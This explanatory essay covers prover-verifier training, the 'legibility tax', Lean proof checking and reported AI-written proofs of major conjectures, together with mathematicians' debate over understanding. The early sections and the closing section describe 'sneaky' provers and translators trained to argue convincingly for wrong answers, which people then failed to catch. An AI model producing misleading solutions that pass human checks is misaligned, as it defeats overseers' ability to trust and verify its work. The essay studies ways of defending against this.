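Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for the verifier to judge reliably.

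### The legibility tax

Training the model to write checkable solutions made them easier for people to judge, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be right. The researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the first model and 80% for the second.

| Training | Accuracy | Contractors' judgements of the solutions |
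|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Lowest of the three | Reliable |
| Correctness alone | 80% | Slower and less accurate |
| Checkability | 60% | As good as for the starting model |

Contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The sneaky prover's answers would therefore be useful practice material for checkers, but the result also shows that training can produce wrong answers that mislead people.

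Whether readability is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers catch half the wrong solutions from the more accurate model and 90% of those from the readable one, and never reject a correct solution. Out of 1,000 problems, they accept 800 right answers and 100 wrong ones from the more accurate model, and 600 right and 40 wrong from the readable one. Using the readable model lowers the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 11% to 6%, but readers get 200 fewer right answers.

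### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the tax, because their prover used the same text to work out an answer and to justify it. They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its working into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models. They trained a solver only to give correct answers, then froze it. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's working so that a verifier could judge it, without changing the final answer. A sneaky version of the translator learned to argue for wrong answers.

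The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%. A single model was right on 9.6% before any training and only 22.3% after ordinary prover-verifier training.

This nearly eliminates the loss of accuracy, which is not surprising, since the translator only has to copy the final answer. Kim and Lee did not test whether people can check the translated solutions more easily. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured. The 22.3% may also overstate the loss, because the single model had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

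About 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator had to rewrite these too, presenting a false conclusion each time. The method helps only if readers notice the flaws.

A translated solution is a kind of post-hoc explanation, but Rudin's objection to such explanations matters less here because the reader is judging the written argument rather than using it to understand the solver. If every step is correct, the answer is also correct.

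### What Lean checks

A computer can check a mathematical proof much more strictly than a hurried person or a small language model can, if the proof is written in a formal language. Lean is a widely used formal language and proof checker. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed logical rules. Readers need to trust the kernel, but not the person or model that wrote the proof.

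For example, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even looks like this in Lean:

`theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n)`

The first bracket introduces two natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), m and n. The next two brackets state the premises that m and n are even, and the conclusion follows the last colon. Lean's library defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r. A proof can therefore take m = a + a and n = b + b, and show that m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). If the proof used a × b in place of a + b, Lean would reject it.

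Lean cannot check whether this line matches what its author meant. If someone added the premise that m is less than 0, the theorem would cover no cases, because no natural number is less than 0. Lean would then accept a proof of any conclusion, including that m + n is odd. A bad definition can cause a similar problem. If "even" meant only "equal to some number r", every number would be even, and Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even.

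Ordinary notation can also mislead. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore state a different theorem in Lean. People have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof.

### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP within a few hours of each other, settling computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that some families of polynomials in VNP are not in VP. VP contains the families that circuits can compute using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. VNP contains the families formed by adding together values of such polynomials, possibly exponentially many.

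The main example is the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, each combines about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A standard shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the new proofs show that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives Anthropic's bound. For large n, a circuit for the permanent of an n × n table needs at least

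2^(c (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c (log n)^(1/3))

steps, where c is a positive constant. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. It grows very slowly, though. Going from n = 10 to n = 100 million only doubles it. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude, an internal Anthropic model, found the proof and wrote both the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's version has 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元. The same article says people still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean has the same premises and definitions as the one in the paper.

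The definition of a circuit shows why this matters. A circuit may reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the Lean definition had left this out, the theorem would have covered only a more limited kind of calculation, and Lean would still have accepted a proof of that weaker result.

Lean catches some misstatements. For example, in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Someone who forgot to exclude these systems would be trying to prove something false about the permanent, and Lean would reject every attempt. Lean is much more likely to miss an extra premise that makes a theorem too weak than a missing premise that makes it false.

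The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that Lean certifies such proofs to a standard well above what a mathematics journal would normally demand. He expects sceptics to seize on slight deviations between the Lean code and the written paper. Such a deviation may mean that a step in the paper needs correcting, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because Lean has checked the code.

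Lean matters even more when a proof is too long to read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how, days earlier, Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 600 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

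### Knowing that an answer is right and knowing why

A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on one day, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but Aaronson wrote the next day in *Shtetl-Optimized* that almost nobody yet understood any of the new proofs.

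His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years. She told him it was "impossible to read" the paper "without AI help". It relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule out that approach, and she had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to piece together some of the main claims from different parts of the text. She suspected that a more natural proof might exist, but a certificate could not help her find one.

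On 11 September, a month before that release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about this gap. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that it came a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems. Terence Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and say that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

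The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. If companies publish solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems no longer measures how much anyone has learned.

Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, goes further and argues that useful answers depend on understanding, because someone who lacks it will often ask the wrong question, and a correct answer to that question may be of little use. He finds that current models solve problems much better than they explain them, and that their solutions are often cryptic and full of needless calculation. Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar problem on a small scale when they rewarded a model only for correct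 answers.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. People wrote those pages, though, and at least one person understood each part when it was new, whereas a machine-written proof may appear before anyone has understood it.

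Cohn's claim seems too strong for some uses. A programmer who wants an exact, fast circuit for the permanent can stop looking once Lean accepts the theorem, even without understanding why it is true. But a researcher deciding what to try next needs that understanding.

Fortnow's post illustrates the second need. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, explains that many experts saw VP ≠ VNP as a step towards settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow argues that the new proof offers no technique for that harder question, because circuits of additions and multiplications may be much weaker than ordinary computers. He also points out that the proof uses almost none of the algebraic geometry researchers had developed to attack the problem. He couldn't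 have learned either point from Lean's acceptance of the proof.

### What checking one answer leaves open

With a checker as strict as Lean, the model's accuracy mainly affects how many attempts it takes to find a proof. If only one attempted proof in a hundred is correct, Lean rejects the other 99, and the user needs about a hundred attempts per theorem. Users can rely on an accepted proof even if the model is trying to deceive them, as long as they read the formal statement carefully.

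A less reliable checker gives much weaker protection. If a reader misses one wrong solution in twenty and the model is right once in a hundred attempts, the reader will accept about five wrong solutions for every right one. The same reader would accept few wrong solutions from a model that was usually right. Training a model to convince the reader, as in the sneaky role, could raise the miss rate well above one in twenty.

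Each new answer also needs its own check. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks covered every input in a stated range, but Lean's acceptance of Claude's proof covers only one theorem. It doesn't guarantee that Claude's next proof will be correct, and it is no evidence about the quality of Claude's medical advice. Checking a large sample of answers would estimate the error rate for similar questions, as ordinary testing does, but any unchecked answer could still be wrong.

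Most questions have no checker like Lean. Kirchner and colleagues could train their verifier because they knew the answers to the maths problems, and they used only one fairly easy kind of problem. They also point out that some correct answers are hard to justify in words. People easily recognise a friend's face, for example, but can't write an argument that would let a stranger check the identification. A pneumonia prognosis is hard to check for another reason, which is that doctors could confirm every fact a model gave in favour of sending a patient home and still not know whether the patient would survive.
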